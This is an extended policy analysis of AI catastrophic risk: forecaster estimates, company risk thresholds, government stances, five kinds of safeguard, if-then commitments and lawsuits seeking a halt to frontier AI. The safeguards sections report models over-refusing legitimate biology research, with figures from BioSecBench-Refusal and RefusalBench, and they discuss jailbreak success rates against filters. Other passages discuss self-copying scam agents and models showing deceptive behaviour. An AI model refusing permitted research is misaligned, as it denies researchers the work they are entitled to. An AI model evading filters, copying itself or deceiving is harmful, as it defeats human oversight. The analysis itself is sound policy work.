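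GovAI found that attackers are limited by the difficulty of running an operation against dozens or hundreds of targets at once, rather than by any single technical skill. It concludes that a company shouldn't use the $100 billion attack as the trigger for costly safeguards, because an AI that enabled amateurs to carry it out would probably have become more dangerous in other ways first. It considers a $10 billion attack much easier to carry out and a more useful warning threshold.

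RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked 67 forecasters how likely such an attack was on infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. Even a two-hour outage or $1 million in losses would have counted. Their final estimate was 4%, and no such attack occurred. This is weak evidence of skill, because someone who had said 20% would also have expected no attack. The question also closed less than four weeks before the attacks on Minnesota's water systems, though nobody has shown that those attackers used AI.

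The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a broader range of disasters. In May and June 2026, the median expert on its panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely to come by 2035 as later, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance by 2035.

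The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They less often expected it to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. California's definition therefore leaves out one of the disasters they consider most likely, an infrastructure failure caused by simple AI error.

The experts considered much larger disasters much less likely. Their median probability for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. They expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Many respondents named AI-enabled deception as a main cause, but they were not asked whether people or self-funding agents would carry it out.

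An MIT survey gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years. It drew on 272 experts from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that five risks, including "weapons & cyberattacks", stayed above 10% even assuming that society adopted practical countermeasures.

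These estimates are hard to reconcile with FRI's. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, which is higher than the FRI panel's figure for the next 25 years. The real gap is smaller because the MIT risks overlap and the survey also counted severe damage to democracy or privacy. But people who rate two dozen dangers one at a time may well give each a plausible-looking probability without checking the combined probability.

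### How far to trust the numbers

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that biorisk experts gave a median probability of 3% that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.8%. The groups spent months trying to persuade each other and largely failed.

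By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Any forecast of harm that depends on when AI will gain an ability could make the same mistake. The median expert in the worm survey expected the dangerous hacking ability in the early 2030s, and Halstead and Righetti already think that date is too late.

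FRI also found that accuracy on short-term questions was almost no guide to whose long-term forecasts were right. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about catastrophe as the least accurate. Predicting no change beat most individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. A forecaster could build an excellent record this way and still fail to foresee a catastrophe.

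Forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the survey around the laboratory trial, a quarter of forecasters put the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. A few years without an outbreak would not show which group was right.

The surveys are more useful for comparisons than for estimating the absolute level of risk. Forecasters who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree that a certain safeguard would cut most of it, or that novices succeeding at hands-on tasks is more worrying than a high test score. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, explores a way to make such judgements easier to check. It models cyber risk with a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of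 separate steps so that test results can inform each one, and applies the method to phishing.

### Scientific and official assessments

Scientific bodies have mostly declined to give probabilities. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, describes the evidence for each danger and recommends no policies. In it, Bengio and colleagues treat AI's role in scams and fraud as well documented, but they are far less certain about the real-world risk from biological and chemical weapons. They judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

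That last judgement, and the report's treatment of cyberattacks, came out two months before Mythos Preview. The National Academies' more recent *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* warns that frontier AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, by cutting the time, expertise and effort an attack takes. It adds that hacking ability is growing faster than the means of measuring it. It also says that the advantage could move to defenders later, with enough investment.

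The UK AI Security Institute publishes measurements of what models can do. It is therefore confident about narrow claims, such as that a model completed a simulated attack, but largely leaves open whether such capabilities would lead to real harm. National risk assessments contain little about AI specifically. Britain's 2023 risk register classed AI as a chronic risk, a long-running problem with no single likelihood. US intelligence agencies judge that several states probably have chemical and biological programmes, but that is an assessment of those states, not of AI.

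### What the companies have concluded

AI companies have to assess each model's dangers before they release it, and many of their judgments are precautionary. When a company says its model has reached a risk threshold, it may mean that tests confirmed a dangerous ability, or only that tests failed to rule one out.

| Model | Area | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | CBRN weapons | Could not rule it out |
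| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons | Treats the threshold as reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | New chemical and biological weapons | Below the threshold |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons | "High" as a precaution, without definitive evidence |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Cyberattacks | "High" as a precaution, without definitive evidence |
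| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Cyberattacks | "Critical", OpenAI's top level |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | CBRN weapons | Reached an early-warning level |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Cyberattacks | Reached an early-warning level, but not the threshold |

Google sets its early-warning levels below its thresholds to leave time for preparation, and both of its entries predate the hacking advances of 2026. Written policies do not fully show what worries a company. Anthropic has no formal threshold for cyberattacks, yet it restricted Mythos Preview more tightly than its biological rules had ever required for a model, initially limiting access to about 150 vetted organisations.

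AI companies have moved from acting as a precaution to stating outright what a model can do in cyber, but they have moved less far in biology. Anthropic's 2025 decision on Opus 4, which EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* describes as among the first of its kind, was based on uncertainty about what the model could do. Anthropic has since made stronger statements, but these are still based on planning exercises and experts' opinions.

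Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger and of playing it down, and both suspicions are reasonable. Exaggeration can help a company attract customers and investors, because a model that sounds frightening also sounds powerful. It could also lead to strict rules that burden smaller rivals. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Companies in the lead might have less to lose from a slowdown than those behind them.

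But a reputation for danger can also hurt a company. On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable went offline for every user. A company that issued warnings only for publicity would have had reason to regret them. The British institute's tests also support the claims about hacking, so exaggeration is unlikely to explain them. Exaggeration is harder to rule out in biology, where outsiders have confirmed less.

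The opposite suspicion is that a company under pressure to release a model will judge its safeguards good enough. Anthropic was assessing its own product when it described the risk from Mythos 5.1 as "low, but still not negligible", and outsiders can't check that judgment as easily as they can repeat a hacking test.

### The Trump administration and China

President Trump's statements on AI risk changed considerably in autumn 2026, though less than the headlines suggest. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's call, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers "that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). But he accepted that AI needed some regulation. A day later he called the risks a "hoax" and said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*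 (2026).

At the end of September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force is to consult infrastructure operators, among others, but its first stated aim is to keep America ahead in AI. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter.

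In an interview broadcast on 8 November, Trump said that AI's risks were manageable and signalled that he would accept guardrails (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). He offered to work on them with Democrats, provided the guardrails did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. In the same speech he said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)).

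He had mentioned guardrails in September too, so the lasting change is that he stopped dismissing the danger altogether. He has not said which dangers he means or how likely he thinks they are. His government's actions are a better guide than his speeches, and they show more concern. The June directive came three months before the "hoax" remark, and federal agencies warned about AI-generated attack scripts in August. In FRI's survey, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The directive came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count as such a restriction because both models had already been released.

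China regulates AI more directly than the United States does. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the state-run Global Times that China had built a fairly complete system of rules, including specific ones for AI agents and for AI that imitates people, according to 凤凰网's *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026). She said it remained to be seen whether Washington would follow Trump's words with concrete federal measures. A state newspaper has an obvious interest in that contrast, and rules on agents do not show that Beijing takes pandemics or runaway software more seriously, or that it wants a joint agreement. Before meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

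### Where the four groups agree and differ

Experts, companies and governments come closest to agreement on AI-assisted fraud, which already happens, and on hacking, where tests are public and fairly easy to repeat. They differ most over biological weapons. Companies act on this threat although scientists call it very uncertain and forecasters consider it unlikely in any one year. Precautions can still make sense because the harm could be so large. Hardly anyone has published an estimate of the threat from agents that copy themselves.

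| Scenario | Forecasters | Scientific and official bodies | AI companies | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on power and water | Cyberattacks and AI errors are among the likeliest sources of major harm | Attackers probably gain in the near term | Hacking ability confirmed, no separate threshold for infrastructure | Agencies report AI-generated scripts in use |
| Biological weapons | 0.2% to 0.3% a year for a major outbreak, up to 1.5% with stronger AI | Substantial uncertainty | Thresholds treated as reached, largely from caution | No public estimate of AI's effect |
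| Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons | No comparable estimate | Uncertain for chemical weapons, little on the rest | Chemical grouped with biological, the rest now a low priority | Concern mainly about other states' programmes |
| Self-copying scam agents | Higher fraud losses, no estimate for self-copying | Fraud well documented, loss of control beyond the models of early 2026 | Fraud cases published, no replication threshold | FBI counts AI-related fraud, no estimate for self-copying |

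## The argument for safeguards before a disaster

People who want to restrict advanced AI before it causes a disaster usually rely on four premises:

1. The harm could be very large and hard to reverse.
2. AI adds materially to the probability of that harm, or soon will.
3. Safeguards lower the probability at an acceptable cost.
4. Waiting for clear evidence would mean acting too late.

The argument works only if all four claims are true. Someone can agree that an engineered epidemic would be terrible and still think that AI adds little to the danger, or that the available safeguards don't work. A person who is 80% confident in each claim, and treats them as independent, should be only 41% confident in all four. That may still be enough to justify safeguards, just as it is sensible to insure a house that will probably never burn down, but it depends on how much the safeguards cost.

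### Damage that nobody could pay for

Governments often let companies sell risky products and make them pay for any damage. This deters carelessness only if the company can pay. In November 2026 Anthropic warned investors in a stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against leading AI companies. The warning suggests that the threat of a lawsuit won't deter companies enough, because a company worth $500 billion loses no more in a $5 trillion disaster than in a $500 billion one. It is little evidence that a catastrophe is likely, since companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from their own shareholders.

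Bengio and colleagues add that many of AI's harms fall on third parties and that it is unclear whether existing liability law suits AI. Even if it does, compensation cannot undo deaths from an epidemic.

Sceptics can reply that the known harms are nothing like this. Hackers have caused boil-water notices, scammers have taken people's savings, and the costliest well-documented computer worm did about $10 billion of damage, from which most victims recovered. That record is a fair reason to doubt that every AI danger needs special rules, but it does little to show that an engineered epidemic couldn't kill 100,000 people, since natural epidemics have killed far more.

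### How much AI adds

Hacking provides the best evidence that AI adds to the danger. During 2026, models went from failing a simulated attack on a company's network to completing it in most attempts. In biology, the case that the newest models add to the danger still depends on planning exercises and expert opinion.

Critics reply that AI adds little risk. Much of the information is already in textbooks, an attacker also needs materials and a motive, and AI gave beginners no clear overall advantage in the eight-week laboratory trial. But that trial ruled out only a very large effect, and it tested models that developers have since replaced. Even a small increase in the chance of an enormous harm can matter more than a large increase in the chance of a minor one.

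Evidence from real use doesn't settle the dispute. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company found about 35 potentially worrying biological research efforts in 30 days of activity, but could not tell whether the researchers meant harm. The finding shows that scientists want help with sensitive work, but not that any of them was building a weapon.

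### Five kinds of safeguard

| Safeguard | How it lowers the risk | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | The model withholds dangerous help | They also block some legitimate work | They may not survive in an open-weight model |
| Limits on who may use a model | Only vetted people get the strongest abilities | Small organisations and newcomers miss out | A vetted person can still do harm |
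| Protection of weights | Criminals and foreign states can't steal the model | Security spending and slower research | It does nothing once a developer publishes the weights |
| Testing before release | Developers find dangerous abilities in time to respond | Delay and expense | Tests miss some abilities, and accidents can happen during testing |
| Duties to report | Governments and other companies learn about problems | Paperwork and some loss of secrecy | A report of an incident comes after the incident |

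A refusal comes from the model itself, which its developer has trained to turn down dangerous requests. A filter is a separate system that reads the conversation and can block an answer.

Filters can work well with modest drawbacks. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that new filters cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. The filters blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power.

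*BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 frontier models on dangerous biological questions and found a gap of more than 90 percentage points between the highest and lowest refusal rates. It also found that a model can refuse more of these questions without refusing more ordinary biology questions, so some of the weaker developers could probably improve their safeguards without inconveniencing many customers.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them as agents, had less encouraging results. Frontier models missed many concealed threats while refusing a significant share of routine research, partly because they reacted to alarming words rather than to the biology. Better filters could reduce both kinds of error.

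### The burden on biologists and security researchers

Mistaken refusals can be rare on average but still heavily affect a few people. Suppose one conversation in 200 is about biology, and a filter makes all its extra mistakes there. An extra 0.38% of refusals overall would mean it wrongly blocked 76% of the biology conversations. These proportions are invented, but they show why a company and a biologist can honestly disagree about whether the company's filters are too strict.

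In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), two biologists describe asking several models about a laboratory method for analysing patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and the best answers scored 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The test cost $4.59. It used one question and one judge, so it is weak evidence about which model is best. But it is a clear example of a refusal that delayed legitimate researchers and would not have stopped a malicious person, since other models supplied the answer.

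Nobody has good figures for the total burden. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compared 19 frontier models on biological research questions, notes that companies compete to advertise lower rates of mistaken refusal but have no shared evidence for their claims about scientific work.

One remedy is to give verified scientists a less restricted model than the public gets. *BioSecBench-Refusal* favours different standards for the two groups. However, checking someone's job does not reveal what they intend. The people in the five cases Anthropic published were working scientists who had got around its restrictions. Gounder points out that Anthropic blocked them voluntarily and that no law required it to.

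Security researchers have a similar problem, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to about 150 vetted organisations. Even if all of them had been American water utilities, they would have made up only 0.1% of the country's 152,000 public water systems. Early access makes sense for organisations that make widely used software, because they can pass the benefits on to their customers. But a utility with a badly configured network gains little when other organisations have access.

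Restrictions therefore sacrifice some defensive uses, which is easiest to justify while an ability is new and few attackers have it. Once attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, restrictions mainly hurt the people who obey them.

### When restrictions stop working

That point may come quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack on a corporate network. About four months later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had completed it in one of ten attempts, and by September Kimi K3 was available with open weights. It was much less reliable than the best closed models, but restricting those models could not prevent people from getting the ability elsewhere.

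Specialised biological tools are more open still. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 such tools have any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% have high potential for misuse and 61.5% of those are fully open, so about one in seven of the best tools is both.

Safeguards achieve less if they delay a risk only briefly. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought that safeguards, including DNA screening, would remove about 89% of the epidemic risk that AI had added. Suppose they were right, but an open-weight model undid the whole benefit after six months. If the added risk stayed constant, the safeguards would prevent only about 15% of that risk over three years.

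Supporters of safeguards have two good replies. Each new generation of models has its own delay before open-weight models catch up, so the most dangerous current model can stay restricted even as older abilities spread. Defenders can also use that time to fix software or pass a law on DNA screening. Both replies assume that open-weight developers remain behind, and the second also assumes that defenders will use the delay.

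Some safeguards can remain in an open-weight model after its release. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing certain material from the training data kept models from learning about biological threats. This is more promising than training a model to refuse requests, because the model never learns the dangerous material. It works only if developers choose to do it, and a Chinese company does not have to follow a California law on models it offers only in China.

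### Who decides

Safeguards also give power to whoever runs them. When only a few firms have the strongest models, those firms choose which hospitals, banks and governments get the best defensive tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that widespread reliance on a few models also creates single points of failure, since a flaw in one can affect every service built on it.

Companies that agree to slow AI development together may face legal trouble. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that in September, AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". The users argue that the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or another part of government for regulation, according to Fortune's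 *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

A public rule can apply to every company and be challenged in court, whereas a private agreement among the leading companies can protect their position. But government control doesn't remove the problem of concentrated power. In June, one federal directive about foreign users led to Claude Fable 5 going offline for everyone. Published criteria for access and a right of appeal would help whether a company or a government controls access.

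### The evidence dilemma

Even people who accept all this may prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they have it.

Waiting is risky because the relevant evidence arrives more slowly than new models. The main trial with beginners took more than a year, although the laboratory work lasted eight weeks. Legislation is also slow, and in California a year passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. Developers also know things about their models that they don't publish, so outsiders can be waiting for evidence that already exists.

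Acting early also has dangers, because a rule can go out of date as fast as a test result. SB 53 covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which may make such thresholds less useful.

Some early measures avoid much of the dilemma because they produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, recommends that policymakers establish reporting systems for frontier developers. If the danger proves small, developers will have done some extra paperwork, and their reports will help show that stricter rules are unnecessary.

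### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* tries to avoid the choice between acting now and waiting. It specifies in advance what a developer must do if a model gains a certain ability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), whose author helped develop the idea, works through an example about weapons:

- *If* a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon,
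- *then* the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably keep even a determined person from getting that advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model, or even keep it. This commitment is attractive because people can sign it even if they disagree about when the ability will arrive. Those who expect it next year get protection by then, while those who think it will never arrive give up little except the cost of testing.

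The example also shows how quickly the "if" condition can be met. In September 2024 its author thought that even the best models probably lacked such abilities. Eight months later Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a related, less demanding threshold. A government that started drafting a rule only then would not have had it ready in time.

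The "if" in an if-then commitment is harder to test than to write. The ideal experiment would be to have beginners try to make a real weapon with a model's help, but nobody should run that experiment, so developers use easier tests. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. The usual solution is to leave a margin and act when a model gets close to meeting the condition. The commitment therefore still involves precaution, and the disagreement is then about how large the margin should be.

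Another weakness of voluntary commitments is that a company can change the condition that triggers them before it becomes inconvenient. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both removed their thresholds for autonomous replication, one of them about nine months after introducing it. They may have had good reasons, but they didn't need anyone outside the company to agree. Bengio and colleagues report that companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and that when a developer decides a model's remaining risk is acceptable, there is no established way to check that decision before release.

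*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, takes this worry further by arguing that companies should honour the commitments they would probably have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour. It concludes that companies should pause, because models have now met such conditions. The post is a good reminder that people get used to warning signs, but hindsight makes it easy to pick thresholds that models have already crossed. The fact that no catastrophe followed is also some evidence that those thresholds were too low.

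### Can precaution justify anything?

If a large enough disaster justifies action without clear evidence, almost any restriction can seem reasonable. Anyone can imagine a danger with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, which gives an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. People can also imagine disasters resulting from restrictions, such as a pandemic that unrestricted AI would have cured.

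Precaution needs limits, and one way to set them is to compare the cost of each measure with a range of estimates of its benefit. The same experts expected safeguards to cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, which would save at least 850 expected lives a year. At roughly $13 million per life, about what US agencies use to assess regulations, that benefit is worth $11 billion a year. If the experts overestimated the benefit a hundredfold, which is possible given how widely forecasters disagree, it is worth about $110 million a year.

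Better filters and compulsory DNA screening might be worth their cost even at the lower figure. A halt to frontier development would probably cost far more than $11 billion a year, so this danger alone would not justify it on these numbers. Supporters of a halt can point out that 100,000 deaths is a minimum and that they also fear human extinction, but they would then need evidence about extinction rather than influenza.

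Researchers should also be able to test how a danger would lead to harm. The biological scenario meets this condition because they can test individual steps with harmless materials. A vague fear of runaway AI does not meet it, which was Dubber and Lazar's complaint about much of the literature.

### The case for resilience

A different response to uncertainty is to make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation built around this idea. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast that transformation happens.

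Many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics expect superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle, and those critics concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between these views, arguing that institutions are valuable but need serious reform. Their position develops an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet instead of treating it as a separate species.

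They argue for resilience because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case keeping dangerous abilities away from people would not be enough. They want a broad mix of defences and call resilience the most neglected part of it. They do not oppose all restrictions, since they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

Resilience has a great advantage over a filter because it helps whether or not the attacker used AI, and regardless of which model it was or who made it. A water plant that staff can run by hand is safer from Iranian hackers, an escaped agent and an ordinary software failure. Resilience is also an answer to the evidence dilemma, because most of the money spent on it would be well spent even if AI turned out to be harmless.

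The weakness is that if organisations change slowly, defenders will adapt slowly too, while a small group of attackers can adopt a new model in an afternoon. American regulators could not even make water utilities take basic security measures. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks, so some systems may be getting less resilient.

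Resilience also works best for harm that people can repair. Early detection, protective equipment and faster vaccine production would save many lives in an epidemic, but the first victims would still die. Combining restrictions with resilience therefore works better than using either alone. Bengio and colleagues call this *defence in depth*. If three independent safeguards each stop 70% of the attempts that reach them, only 2.7% of attempts get through all three. Real safeguards are rarely independent, so more would get through in practice.

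ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence against biological weapons. The right layers depend on the attacker. Controls on information and materials may block a lone attacker, but mostly won't stop a state programme, which other governments have to deter.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

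On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits went much further and asked a court in San Francisco to stop the development of the most advanced AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to bar them from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

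The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's enjoyment of their property. To show that they were harmed themselves, the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

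The plaintiffs take much of their evidence from the defendants. They cite incidents, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, and warnings by company leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for instance, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about one in four. The plaintiffs argue that if companies believe such things, they should not be free to continue.

This effectively exposes an inconsistency, but the warnings are opinions, and Amodei's figure covers far more than weapons, blackouts and scams. The heading of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) describes systems that "proliferate bioweapons", though there is no public case of anyone making a biological weapon with AI's help.

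Unlike filters and release rules, a halt would also prevent accidents with unreleased models. But it would stop the five defendants from building better defensive tools, while developers elsewhere, including those of the leading open-weight models, carried on. The plaintiffs therefore need a stronger argument that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks than supporters of testing or filters do.

Other plaintiffs are asking for less. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models follow human values. Both requests resemble if-then commitments, except that a court would enforce them.

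### Where the argument is strongest

| Scenario | Large and hard to reverse? | Does AI add materially? | Do safeguards on AI help at acceptable cost? | Is waiting dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and water | Only if the outage is long and widespread | Yes for hacking, unproven for long outages | Somewhat, but utilities' own defences matter more | Less so, because smaller attacks give warning |
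| Biological weapons | Yes | Plausible, but unproven in the laboratory for current models | Probably, with a real burden on biologists | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Deaths are permanent, but the harm doesn't spread by itself | Uncertain, mainly for trained people | Probably, if added to biological filters | Somewhat |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes for nuclear, usually less for radiological | Little for terrorists | Controls on materials matter more | Less so while those controls hold |
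| Self-copying scam agents | Not from fraud alone | Yes for fraud, unproven for long survival | Yes for hosted models, little for open-weight copies | Yes if copies become hard to remove |

The argument is strongest for biological weapons, even though the evidence that AI adds to the danger is weaker there than in hacking. The harm would be so large and permanent that even a modest probability justifies safeguards, and the first attack could be the disaster. Another reason is that one of the best safeguards, DNA screening, works whether or not an attacker's model has open weights.

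For power and water, the argument supports spending on utilities more clearly than it supports restricting models. Early access for defenders is worthwhile, but the attacks of 2026 exploited equipment that operators could have taken off the public internet. Small attacks are also far more common than catastrophic ones, so governments can learn from them if companies and utilities have to report them.

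The argument is weak for nuclear weapons, despite the enormous harm they could do, because a chatbot filter changes little while governments guard the nuclear material. Chemical weapons are a less clear case. Companies already run filters for biology, so covering chemistry as well should take comparatively little extra work, and trained chemists would benefit most from better advice.

If a scam agent uses a hosted model, the developer can wait for evidence before acting, because it can close the account. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so it should be tested beforehand for the ability to copy itself and stay hidden.
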